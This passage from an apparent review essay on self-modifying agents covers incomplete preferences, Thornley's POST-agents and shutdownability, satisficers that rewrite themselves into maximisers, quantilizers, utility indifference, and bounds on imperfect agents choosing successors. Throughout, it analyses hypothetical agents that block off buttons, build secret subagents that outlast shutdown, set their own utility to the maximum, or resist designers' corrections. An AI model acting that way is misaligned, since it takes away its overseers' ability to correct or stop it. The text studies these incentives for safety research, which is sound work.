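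One commenter objected that some trades can never happen, such as bringing somebody back from the dead. Wentworth agreed that if a trade has no chance of happening, the agent is indifferent to adding a ranking that would allow it.

### Avoiding the loss without a new ranking

Thornley answers that the agent can follow a rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has swapped A+ for B will then refuse to swap B for A. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't rank B against A.

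The rule never forces an agent to choose something it likes less if its preferences are transitive, it knows what swaps are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the rule forbade an option because it was worse than A+, and the only alternative was worse still. Both options would be worse than A+, so an agent that looked ahead would not have given up A+ to reach them.

In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley extended the rule to cover missed gains. The agent compares whole sequences of swaps and rejects any sequence whose result is worse than another's according to at least one of the agent's utility functions and better according to none. If the agent starts with A and can swap it for B and then B for A+, it rejects keeping A. It may stop at B or go on to A+, and it still doesn't rank B against A or A+.

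Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves more general results for a similar rule. At each step, the agent considers the plans its preferences now allow, rules out any that it earlier ranked below another of them, and picks any plan that remains. Petersen shows that an agent with incomplete preferences can use this rule to avoid every foreseeable sequence of choices that leaves it worse off, even when chance affects what happens.

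### Does the rule remove the reason for a contract?

If the agent foresees every swap, it doesn't need a contract, because the rule already prevents the loss. Thornley adds that an agent that cannot foresee a swap has no reason to change itself either, since it doesn't know what it is missing. Wentworth replied that real agents are usually between these two cases, planning ahead without knowing which trades will come up, as with the two changes worth +3 and −1.

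Thornley's simple rule doesn't help there. An agent that vetoes the first change has turned down something it doesn't rank against its present position, so it has broken no rule. The version that compares whole plans does better, if it scores each plan by what each party expects:

| Plan | First party | Second party |
|---|---|---|
| Veto both changes | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only the first | 1.5 | −0.5 |
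| Accept only the second | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept both | 1 | 1 |

The rule excludes vetoing both changes, because accepting both is better for each party, but it allows the other three plans. If the agent tosses a coin between accepting only the first change and accepting only the second, each party expects 0.5, and both would still gain from a contract to accept both. The incentive to make such a contract seems to disappear completely only if the agent also applies the rule to how it breaks ties. It will then choose as the contract would have required, without ranking either change above the present position in general. If the agent had known from the start that the first change was coming, it could still have accepted or vetoed that change.

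This argument assumes that the agent should care about its odds even when it can't rank the individual results. In the pizza example, the contract with the lottery replaces a 20% chance of mushroom with a 20% chance of pepperoni. But on any given evening it replaces either mushroom with anchovy or anchovy with pepperoni, and the pair can't rank the two toppings in either swap. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that a rational agent must prefer the better odds in such cases. They reject the rival principle that an agent may keep any gamble guaranteed not to give it a worse result than the alternative. If they are right, an agent that keeps both vetoes is making a mistake by its own standards, and Wentworth and Lorell's argument applies to it.

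An agent with no reason to complete its preferences may also have no reason to keep them incomplete. Thornley conceded this in the same discussion and said he was still looking for a solution. If the agent came to prefer A to B, it would choose A from then on, which would not be a loss by its present preferences. Thornley suggested training agents to want to keep their present pattern of preferences, but said he wouldn't want to rely on this.

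The gap in the agent's preferences might then disappear by chance. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose between A and B, and somebody offers it a patch that would make it always choose A. The agent doesn't rank getting A for certain against an even chance of A or B, and even a dollar for accepting may not make it prefer the patch. If it also tosses a coin to decide whether to accept, it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of refusing ten such offers in a row. The change is also hard to reverse, because a successor that prefers A will refuse a patch that restores the coin toss. An agent that keeps what it has when options are unranked would refuse the original patch every time, but its vetoes also give it a reason to sign contracts.

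### Acting as if the ranking were complete

Thornley's rule makes an agent's choices depend on what it has turned down before. Suppose the agent has given up A+ for B, and someone unexpectedly offers it A. It has to refuse, even though it doesn't rank A against B. Petersen calls this effect "trammelling" and asks whether an agent that makes enough choices will end up acting as if its preferences were complete.

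He finds that it won't. If the agent discovers only new routes to options it already knew about, it can choose between the unranked ones as freely as before. New options can restrict its choice, but only up to a point. Suppose its options fall into classes, such as eggs and albums, and it can rank options within a class but not across classes. However many choices it has made, it can still choose freely between the best egg and the best album.

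Wentworth objected that, as he understood the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start, perhaps at random, and then behaves as if it had a complete ranking that favours this plan. Petersen compared the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will get there, but it still doesn't prefer the hay to the water.

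Wentworth worried that an agent might randomly pick a plan in which nobody presses its off button, and then actively prevent people from pressing it. Petersen answered that his rule was only one part of the design, and that Thornley's other conditions were meant to prevent this. He admitted that he had not yet worked out how an agent meeting all the conditions would behave.

### Lives of different lengths

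An AI system that can achieve more by staying on has a reason to resist being switched off. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proposed solving this by training systems to have incomplete preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) sets out a later version of his proposal. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. A POST-agent that makes paperclips prefers 100 clips to 50 if both lives are equally long, but it never ranks a short life against a long one, however much either is improved. It has no preference between a short life with 10 clips and a long life with a million, whereas a large enough improvement to the egg or the album would create a preference between them.

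If the agent's preferences were complete, it would have to value a short life and a long one exactly equally to have no preference between them. One extra clip in the long life would then give it a reason to resist shutdown, and one extra clip in the short life would give it a reason to seek shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists several other assumptions that the underlying theorem needs, including that the agent doesn't care whether somebody has tampered with the button, only about the prospects that result.

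Thornley uses random choice rather than vetoes. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), an agent counts as lacking a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. Designers can train an agent to do this by giving it less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, while preventing it from remembering which lengths it chose before, so that it can vary its choices only by randomising. Thornley reports that the method worked well in simple reinforcement-learning agents, and Cullen, Garland and colleagues extend the work to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026).

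An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would not be safe. But an agent in use can rarely be sure how long it will run, so its options are usually gambles that all give some chance to the same possible run lengths. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, a POST-agent ranks these gambles as if it were certain it couldn't affect the chance of shutdown at any moment. He calls this property Neutrality+.

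Suppose a paperclip maker can spend one clip on blocking its off button:

| | Clips if shutdown is early | Clips if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 100 | 50% | 55 |
| Block the button | 9 | 99 | 99% | 98.1 |

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser blocks the button. The neutral agent ignores the change in the chance of late shutdown. It does not block the button, because blocking would lose it one clip whether shutdown came early or late.

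One worry is that such an agent would complete its preferences to protect itself from losses. Thornley replies that it can avoid losses by making a plan and sticking to it, as in the case of A+, B and A. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it lets past events affect a choice between the same two options. Thornley says their objection hardly matters to an engineer, who only needs to be able to train agents to behave this way.

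His reply deals with the pressure from sure losses. Neutrality+ seems to give the agent further protection, because it also applies to offers of a rewrite. If the paperclip maker became an ordinary maximiser, its successor would give up a clip to block the button. By the maker's present standards, that is a loss of one clip at either length, so it refuses the rewrite. But it would accept if the rewrite came with two extra clips, and it would be indifferent if its successor could block the button without giving up any clips. Neutrality is therefore somewhat more stable than the one-day stamp maker's short horizon, but a small side benefit can still lead the agent to remove it.

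### Subagents of a neutral agent

Thornley's paper is mainly about whether an agent allows itself to be shut down. It leaves out the stronger requirement, from Soares and others, that an agent remain correctable even as it modifies itself and creates new agents. Suppose the paperclip maker could build a subagent that would make 500 clips, most of them after people had shut the maker down. With the subagent, the maker would expect 510 clips instead of 10 if it is shut down early, and 600 instead of 100 if it is shut down late. It would therefore build the subagent and prefer a design that people would find hard to switch off.

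Thornley expects people to be able to handle this. Making a new agent would probably require training, so the maker would also have trouble getting the new agent to do what the maker wants. He also thinks designers can watch for and train against the creation of such agents more easily than they can guard against every form of resistance to shutdown. And since a POST-agent won't give anything up to make an early shutdown less likely, he argues that it won't give anything up to build subagents in secret.

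The argument about secrecy seems to depend on what people do when they find the subagent. If they shut down the maker, secrecy only lengthens the maker's life, and the maker won't give anything up for that. If they dismantle the subagent and leave the maker running, the maker loses up to 500 clips and lives just as long, so it would have an ordinary reason to give something up to hide the subagent.

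## An agent that settles for enough, or is restrained by design

Thornley's proposal restrains an agent by leaving gaps in its preferences. Other designs leave the preferences complete and limit how hard the agent pursues them. The simplest is a satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold, whereas a maximiser picks the best option it can find. Satisficing is irrational under expected utility theory, because a satisficer may choose an option even when it knows that a better one is just as easy to take.

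*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes an agent that wants paperclips and has a threshold of 9. It is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximiser would keep making more, and one whose utility stopped rising at ten would keep counting the ones it had.

A threshold on expected utility is different from a cap on utility. Suppose a gamble has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. Its expected yield is 10, so a satisficer with a threshold of 9 accepts it. An expected-utility maximiser whose utility is capped at nine paperclips values the gamble at 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so it would much rather just make nine.

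### Whether a satisficer wants to become a maximiser

Armstrong argued that a satisficer which can improve itself can very easily reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so it can expect to do at least as well as a satisficer, unless other agents punish it for being a maximiser. If the satisficer would need a complicated plan to reach its threshold, it may find it simpler to rewrite itself and leave the planning to its successor. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely as maximisers to be dangerous.

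Suppose a satisficer has to complete a task, success is worth 1, and its threshold is 0.9.

| Option | Expected utility | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | No |
| Do the task by hand | 0.92 | Yes |
| Ask a person to help | 0.95 | Yes |
| Build a maximiser to do it | 0.99 | Yes |

The satisficer can build the maximiser, but it has no more reason to do so than to do the work itself. Several commenters made this objection to Armstrong, and one added that a satisficer isn't well defined until somebody specifies what it does when several options are good enough.

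If the agent chooses at random among the acceptable options, it builds the maximiser one time in three. If it takes the first acceptable option it finds, its choice depends on the order of its search. Armstrong's argument is strongest in this case, because "build a maximiser" may be easier to think of than a detailed plan. If the agent breaks ties by expected utility, it is already a maximiser.

Even a small chance of self-modification grows with repeated choices, as it did for the agent that tossed a coin over each offer of a patch. If the satisficer chooses at random each day among twenty acceptable options, one of which is to become a maximiser, the chance that it is still a satisficer after 100 days is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

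Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer approves of building another satisficer, but it may also approve of building a maximiser.

Armstrong replied to the objection about ties that becoming a maximiser would meet the threshold, while remaining a satisficer might not. A commenter gave the example of Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, who is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9, or turn them down and get 10. She knows that she would take the 9, because they meet her threshold, so before the toss she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5. As a maximiser she would choose the 10, so she would expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. Only becoming a maximiser meets her threshold, so she rewrites herself as one.

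Sally doesn't have to become a maximiser in general, though, because a patch that only made her turn down the first prize would also be worth 9. A UDT satisficer would need no patch, because it chooses a whole policy before the toss. Armstrong took this to mean that a UDT satisficer would often behave like a maximiser. A commenter replied that it would still break ties in its old way whenever several policies met its threshold.

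Requiring that expected utility never drop back below the threshold doesn't help. One participant in the discussion pointed out that the agent would then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, so that no later bad news could lower its expected utility.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a design that specifies how to choose among good options. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible act a probability, such as how likely a person would be to do it. It ranks the acts by expected utility and, starting from the best, keeps acts until their base probabilities add up to a fraction q. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards 0 it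 approaches a maximiser limited to acts with nonzero base probability.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's central result and proves it. Take an act with base probability p. If it ranks below the best fraction, the quantilizer never chooses it. If it is inside, the quantilizer divides its probability by q, so that the probabilities of the remaining acts add up to 1. If it straddles the boundary, only part of its probability counts. In every case,

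chance that the quantilizer chooses the act ≤ p/q.

Suppose a person would do something disastrous one time in a million, so p = 0.000001, and q = 0.01. The quantilizer does it with probability at most p/q = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 choices, even if the act ranks first by expected utility and a maximiser would therefore choose it every time.

The same reasoning limits damage that the designers forgot to include in the utility function, even if they don't know which acts cause it. Each act's contribution to the expected damage grows by a factor of at most 1/q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the expected damage from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

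A satisficer that could build a maximiser finds doing so acceptable if the result is good enough, but a quantilizer treats it like any other act, with a probability set by the base distribution. MIRI points out that maximising is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the base distribution comes from people who almost never hand a task over to a maximiser, the quantilizer will rarely do so either. But if it comes from engineers who build a powerful optimiser for 2% of their tasks, the bound on the act's probability is p/q = 0.02/0.01 = 2, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The quantilizer isn't designed to avoid the act itself, so its restraint depends on the behaviour it samples from.

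### Many choices in a row

The bound applies to one choice. Suppose the agent makes many independent choices, and the disastrous act has a base probability of one in a million each time. The table shows the chance that the quantilizer takes the act at least once, if the probability on each choice is as high as the bound allows.

| Number of choices | Base distribution | 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
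| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |

If the act is a rewrite that removes the quantilizing, it only has to happen once.

The bound weakens faster when the harm takes several steps. Suppose a harmful plan has three steps, each with a base probability of 0.001 given the steps before it. The base distribution produces the whole plan with probability 0.001³, or one in a billion. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately can take each with probability 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, so it can complete the plan with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The plan can therefore become more likely by a factor of (1/q)³, or a million, rather than 100. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and this is one way to see why.

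If the agent instead chose a whole policy once, the limit for the three-step plan would be 0.000000001/0.01, or one in ten million. The agent would then have to stick to that policy, and somebody would need to supply a base distribution over whole policies. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to a standard model of step-by-step decisions, assuming that the hidden cost is a penalty on the reward. Under that assumption, calculating the policy is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation.

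Carey tested single quantilized policies on three simple games, giving the agents a measure of success that differed from the real one. In one game, a jointed robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. Agents trained to maximise the faulty measure exploited it in all three games (the robot leaned and fell over), and quantilizers got better real scores. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better at hopping but somewhat worse in the other two games, a car on a hill and video pinball. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, so the guarantee doesn't match the practical results well.

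The theory also assumes that hidden effects are mostly bad. People's ordinary behaviour might include rare acts whose huge, unnoticed benefits offset the huge, unnoticed harms of other acts. A quantilizer could drop the beneficial acts and keep the harmful ones. *When to use quantilization* concludes that only pure imitation keeps a guarantee for a fully general task, where hidden effects could be arbitrarily large in either direction.

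### An agent with no stake in its off button

Another kind of restraint lets the agent maximise but makes it indifferent to one particular event. Armstrong developed a technique for this called utility indifference, and Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues applied a version of it to an agent with an off button in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it.

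In this model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has a normal utility function U_N that applies if the button isn't pressed, and a shutdown function U_S that applies if it is. The difficulty is deciding how much the agent should value shutdown relative to normal operation.

Suppose the archive program expects to save 1,000 books if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that somebody presses the button. By giving up 10 books, it could change that chance to 10% or to 90%.

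| Value of shutdown | Leave the chance at 50% | Lower it to 10% | Raise it to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 891 | 99 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,091 | 1,899 |
| Adjusted to match normal operation | 1,000 | 990 | 990 |

The program interferes to avoid shutdown if shutdown is worth too little, and tries to bring it about if shutdown is worth too much. Fixing the value of shutdown at 1,000 would work only for a while. If the program then found 500 more books, normal operation would be worth more than shutdown, and the program would again have a reason to interfere.

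Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction that depends on the agent's act a:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

If somebody presses the button, the agent gets U_S + f(a), where U_S rewards shutting down and f(a) is a correction that depends on the agent's earlier action a. The correction adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent's expected utility is then the same whether or not the button is pressed, so it will not give up even one book to change the chance of a press. Once somebody presses the button, f(a) is already fixed, and the agent maximizes U_S by shutting down.

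Soares and colleagues prove that, until then, the agent acts exactly like one that maximises U_N and believes nobody will press the button, even though it may know that somebody might. Acting this way is irrational by the standard that an agent should act on its actual probabilities. The agent resembles Holtman's planner, whose model contains a stop button that does nothing.

The same feature gives the agent a strange incentive to have its button pressed when things go badly. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it arranges for the button to be pressed whenever the coin lands tails, the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values the arrangement at 10. Soares and colleagues compare this to the way an EDT agent manages the news, as in the blackmail case where paying would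 show that there was no scandal. They suggest that evaluating "not pressed" using counterfactuals instead might remove the problem.

### Restraints that stop at the maker

Utility indifference does not meet the further requirement of Soares and colleagues that the agent's subagents and successors also obey shutdown commands. Suppose the archive program could make a new system obey the button by giving up one book. The second term of f(a) cancels any difference in how U_S rates an obedient and a disobedient system, so the program values the obedient one at 999 and the disobedient one at 1,000. The same applies when the program rewrites itself, so it will not give up anything, however small, to preserve its own shutdown behaviour.

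The fixed value of 1,000 did better here. Suppose the program received it only if everything it had built also shut down, and received 0 otherwise. With a 50% chance of a press, building a new system without shutdown behaviour would reduce the program's expected value by 500, so it would give up one book to avoid that. The correction makes the program indifferent to whether the button is pressed, which also removes its reason to preserve the shutdown behaviour. Soares and colleagues consider this problem fairly fundamental to the technique and harder to fix than the coin problem. Armstrong's own version avoids it, but Soares and colleagues report that his agents still act as if they had false beliefs and can take bad gambles. A later variant, causal indifference, aims for agents that prepare for corrections but don't try to influence them.

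Limits on impact raise a similar difficulty. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) try to define "low impact" so that a powerful AI system would not change the world extensively, even if its goal were simple or dangerous. Naiff and Goel (2023) review this and other proposals in *Low-impact agency*. In the essay series *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong found that subagents can get around such limits. The general reason is the same as for the off button. A limit on what an agent does may not apply to a subagent it makes, and the agent has no reason of its own to extend the limit, just as the one-day stamp maker's short horizon didn't bind its subagent.

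Armstrong's series also examines why some impact penalties are time-inconsistent. An agent with such a penalty would have the same kind of reason to rewrite itself that the hyperbolic discounter has.

### No incentive to change, or an incentive to keep

Take the best successor that has a restraint and the best one that lacks it, and let m be the difference in their value to the present agent:

m = V(best with the restraint) − V(best without it).

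If m is negative, a maximising agent removes the restraint. If m is zero, it has no incentive to change, but the restraint survives only until removing it brings some small gain, such as a slightly faster program or one saved book. If m is positive, the agent has an incentive to keep the restraint and will give up anything less than m to do so. The archive program's love of books, for instance, has a very large m. Utility indifference has an m of zero before counting any losses from keeping the restraint, so if keeping it means losing one book, m becomes −1.

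Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets the more demanding aim that the agent should approve of its shutdown function, add one to its code if it notices that it has none, and preserve the same behaviour in its subagents and successors.

A satisficer doesn't respond to m as long as both successors pass its threshold. One of Armstrong's critics proposed giving the agent a utility of 1 if it expects to make between 8 and 11 paperclips, and 0 otherwise. This agent would have an incentive to keep its target, because a successor that made as many paperclips as possible would overshoot. Armstrong answered that such an agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility function. Nothing limits how hard it works to hit its modest target.

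Designers could try to make the rule impossible to change. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* hypothesises that an agent will avoid maximising only if its designers hard-code its decision algorithm rather than letting it emerge from training. Hard-coding might preserve the algorithm in the original agent, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to build the same algorithm into anything else.

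Designers could also add a penalty for building systems without an off button, which would make m positive for whatever the penalty covers. Soares and colleagues find this unsatisfactory, because an agent that still wants the forbidden result has a reason to look for cases the penalty misses. They think building a system that runs such a search is a mistake even if the search finds nothing. They compare adding the penalty to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread, to compete with the heating coil.

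It is also unclear how large m should be. An agent that put its shutdown behaviour above everything else might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. And if the designers defined safe shutdown incorrectly, an agent with a strong incentive to keep that definition would also have a strong incentive to stop them from correcting it.

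## Agents that judge, choose or verify a rewrite imperfectly

The agents discussed so far have mostly compared their possible successors accurately by their own standards. An agent might instead measure its successors in the wrong way, pick one slightly worse than the best, or be unable to prove that its successor will do what it wants.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, every action a_t = (ǎ_t, π_{t+1}) has two parts. The first, ǎ_t, affects the world, and the second, π_{t+1}, is the policy that will pick the next action. In another version, the agent chooses its next utility function, u_{t+1}, and its behaviour changes to suit the new goal. An agent that doesn't want to change chooses its present policy or utility function again at every step. Ordinary learning doesn't count as a change, because an agent that learns by a fixed rule is still following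 one policy.

The agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later steps by a factor γ, so the most it can get in total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues compare three agents that value an action differently:

- a hedonistic agent uses E[u_{t+1} + γV(π_t)]
- an ignorant agent uses E[u_t + γV(π_t)]
- a realistic agent uses E[u_t + γV(π_{t+1})]

V(π) is the value of the future if policy π picks the later actions. The hedonistic agent scores each moment by the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions whatever rewrite it makes. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts what the new policy will do.

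Suppose γ is 0.9 and the archive program gets a utility of 0.8 at each step for looking after its books, so leaving itself unchanged is worth 8. It could install a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. Its successor would then have no reason to look after the books, and would get only 0.1 per step as measured by the program's present utility function.

| Agent | Value of staying the same | Value of the new utility function |
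|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the hedonistic agent installs the new function, the ignorant agent is indifferent, and the realistic agent refuses.

The paper's first theorem is that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to give itself a utility function that is always 1, since this guarantees the maximum value, 1/(1 − γ). In the paper's example, a chess program sends its moves through a text interface with a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1. Once it does, it has no reason to play good chess. The paper leaves open what happens next. The program may care only about surviving and stopping people from changing its utility function back, which could make it hard to control, or it may not care whether people switch it off.

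The second theorem is that an ignorant agent gives the same value to any two rewrites that accompany the same action in the world. Designers are likely to build such an agent if they assume its actions can affect only the world outside it. A Mars rover of this kind might drive into a rock and damage its own computer, because it expects to choose just as well afterwards. Like an LCDT agent, it has no reason to seek or avoid a harmful rewrite.

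The third theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good, judged by its original utility function. The proof considers one policy change at a time. If the current policy is optimal and a new one would act badly after some possible observation, the agent expects less utility from the new policy because it gives that observation some probability, so it doesn't adopt it. The next policy is therefore optimal too, and the same argument applies to each policy after that.

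In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard had already proved that an agent keeps its utility function and its discounting if it changes its policy only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition and let their agent break ties in any way, because two policies tie only if they are equally good by its original goals. They also point out that Hibbard's conclusion holds even for an ignorant agent, which needs the strict-gain condition to avoid rewriting itself at random.

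### When the theorem applies

Most of the earlier cases in which agents rewrote themselves for good reasons violate an assumption of the third theorem, so they don't contradict it. Everitt and colleagues assume that a rewrite affects the agent's utility and observations only through what its successors then do. A predictor that reads an agent's new code before filling a box breaks this assumption, as does a blackmailer who looks for preferences to exploit. Hibbard similarly assumes that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program. Both results also assume exponential discounting, so neither covers the hyperbolic discounter.

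The proof also requires the agent to give every observation a nonzero probability. Otherwise, a realistic agent could accept a successor that behaves terribly after an event the agent considers impossible. For example, the archive program is certain that fire cannot damage vellum, so it could accept a successor that stops working when it sees vellum burn. Tětek and colleagues therefore claim only that the third theorem holds with probability 1, not that it holds after every conceivable series of observations.

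The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite will do, and Everitt and colleagues would like later work to relax this assumption. The theorem also measures success by the agent's own beliefs, which may be bad even if the agent, judging by those same beliefs, approves of them.

A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its original utility function. If they meant the utility function to change as the agent learned what people value, the agent will want to modify itself to stop learning in this way. Designers also often make a system try unpromising actions to discover whether its model of the world is wrong. A realistic agent may remove this exploration if it estimates that exploring lowers expected utility. In the last two cases, self-modification removes something that the agent sees as a flaw but that its designers included to correct its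 mistakes.

### How much a small mistake can lose

Tětek and colleagues use the same model to ask what happens if the agent is realistic but slightly imperfect. They measure how much future value the agent has lost by a given step, compared with acting perfectly from then on. They consider three kinds of error, each no larger than some small number ε:

- Its goals are wrong if its utility function differs from the correct one by up to ε at any step.
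- Its beliefs are wrong if the probability it gives to any set of next observations is off by up to ε.
- Its choices are imperfect if it may pick any action, including any choice of successor, whose expected value is within ε of the best.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the most an agent could possibly lose is 10. Their bounds are:

| What is imperfect | Largest possible loss | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
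| Goals | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | about 1.65 |
| Choices, by step t | ε/γ^(t−1), up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 |

The factor of 2 in the first formula arises because the agent can undervalue the best plan and overvalue a worse one at the same time. Suppose one action is worth 1 per step and another 0.98, but the agent values both at 0.99. It may take the worse one forever, which loses 0.02 at each step, or 0.2 in total.

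Wrong beliefs can cause larger losses because errors in a forecast build up. If each step's probabilities are off by up to 0.01, the forecast for ten steps ahead can be off by 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 0.1. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 1 at every step until a lamp goes out. One method of tending the lamp never fails and another has a 2% chance of failing at each step, but the agent believes the chance is 1% for both. It may choose the worse method, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.98) = 8.47 instead of 10.

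Self-modification doesn't increase either of these losses. An agent with wrong goals or beliefs still chooses perfectly by its own standards, so the third theorem applies, and its successors do what it would have done. Its mistakes therefore persist, and it has no incentive to correct them.

Self-modification is more dangerous for an agent whose choices are imperfect. An agent that always chooses to within 0.01 of the best would still be doing so at step 67 if it couldn't rewrite itself, but if it can, it may have lost everything by then.

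### Why discounting lets in a bad successor

To the agent at step 1, a loss of size δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ. Suppose the agent is offered a successor that will act perfectly through step 66 and then as badly as possible forever, losing all 10 units of value from step 67 onwards. At step 1 this loss counts as 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096. An agent whose choices can be off by 0.01 might therefore accept this successor.

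The damage can also spread over a series of rewrites. If the first agent tolerates a loss of 0.01, its successor at step 2 can be 0.01/0.9 = 0.0111 below the best, and the successor at step 3 can be 0.0123 below. The possible loss grows about tenfold every 22 steps:

| Step | Largest expected loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

The possible loss reaches its ceiling sooner under heavier discounting. With ε still at 0.01, it does so by step 9 if γ is 0.5 and by about step 918 if γ is 0.99.

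By the first agent's discounted values, none of this is a serious mistake, since it never loses more than 0.01. But it matters to anyone who still cares about the agent's work at step 67. Tětek and colleagues suggest that designers would probably include discounting for practical reasons, such as planning for the distant future taking too much computation. The designers would not want the archive to burn later.

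The bound is also an average over what the agent might observe, so the agent could lose everything much sooner in an unlikely case. Suppose the first observation has a 0.1% chance of being a red light, and the agent accepts a successor that acts as badly as possible after seeing one. If the light appears, the successor would lose 9 units, counted from step 1. The expected loss is only 0.009, so the agent might accept this successor at its first step.

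These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every slightly imperfect agent will deteriorate this way. In the example, the agent has to choose a successor that turns out very badly later from all those that look almost equally good. Random errors might do less harm, but the paper doesn't analyse them for imperfect choices. For wrong goals, it gives an example in which random errors still lose 0.05 on average, a quarter of the worst case.

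An agent that knew how inaccurate its choices were might become more cautious about rewriting itself. But in this model, the agent would make the same kind of error when reasoning about its own inaccuracy, so the knowledge wouldn't necessarily help. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that could reason about its errors more precisely would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. They also exclude any correction by people. If the original agent would still make choices within 0.01 of the best, restoring it at step 67 could lose at most 0.01 and might recover all 10 units.

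### Discounting at the wrong rate

An agent that chooses perfectly but discounts the future too heavily loses no more when it can modify itself, though Tětek and colleagues show that its loss can still be enormous.

Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9 to choose between two plans. The first gives 1 at each of the first six steps, 0.18 at the seventh and nothing afterwards. The second gives nothing for seven steps and then 1 at every step forever.

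| Discount factor | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.78 | 4.78 |
| 0.99 | 6.0 | 93.2 |

The agent is indifferent, so it may choose the first plan and lose about 87.2 out of a possible 100. This is the worst case for these two discount factors. If h is the number of steps in which the agent's own weight falls by half, and γ* is the correct discount factor, the largest loss is roughly

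(2γ*^h − 1)/(1 − γ*),

provided γ is close to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weight halves in about 6.6 steps.

The agent has no reason to correct its discount rate, because the first plan is as good as the second by its present weights. Its successors will be exactly as impatient as it is. But an imperfect chooser with the correct discount factor can start within 0.01 of the best and later lose everything.

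### Rewriting only after a proof

One way to avoid errors of choice is to require proof. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed an agent called the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It rewrites itself only after proving that switching to the new code now will give it higher expected utility than continuing to search. Hibbard notes that equal utility is not enough. Schmidhuber concluded that the machine could even change its utility function, but only if it first proved that the change was useful according to its current one.

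A proof is only as reliable as its axioms, so the archive program might prove that it should keep its false belief about vellum. A Gödel machine also keeps any flaw that it can't prove is worth removing, however strong the other evidence is. Requiring proof can therefore keep out good successors as well as bad ones.

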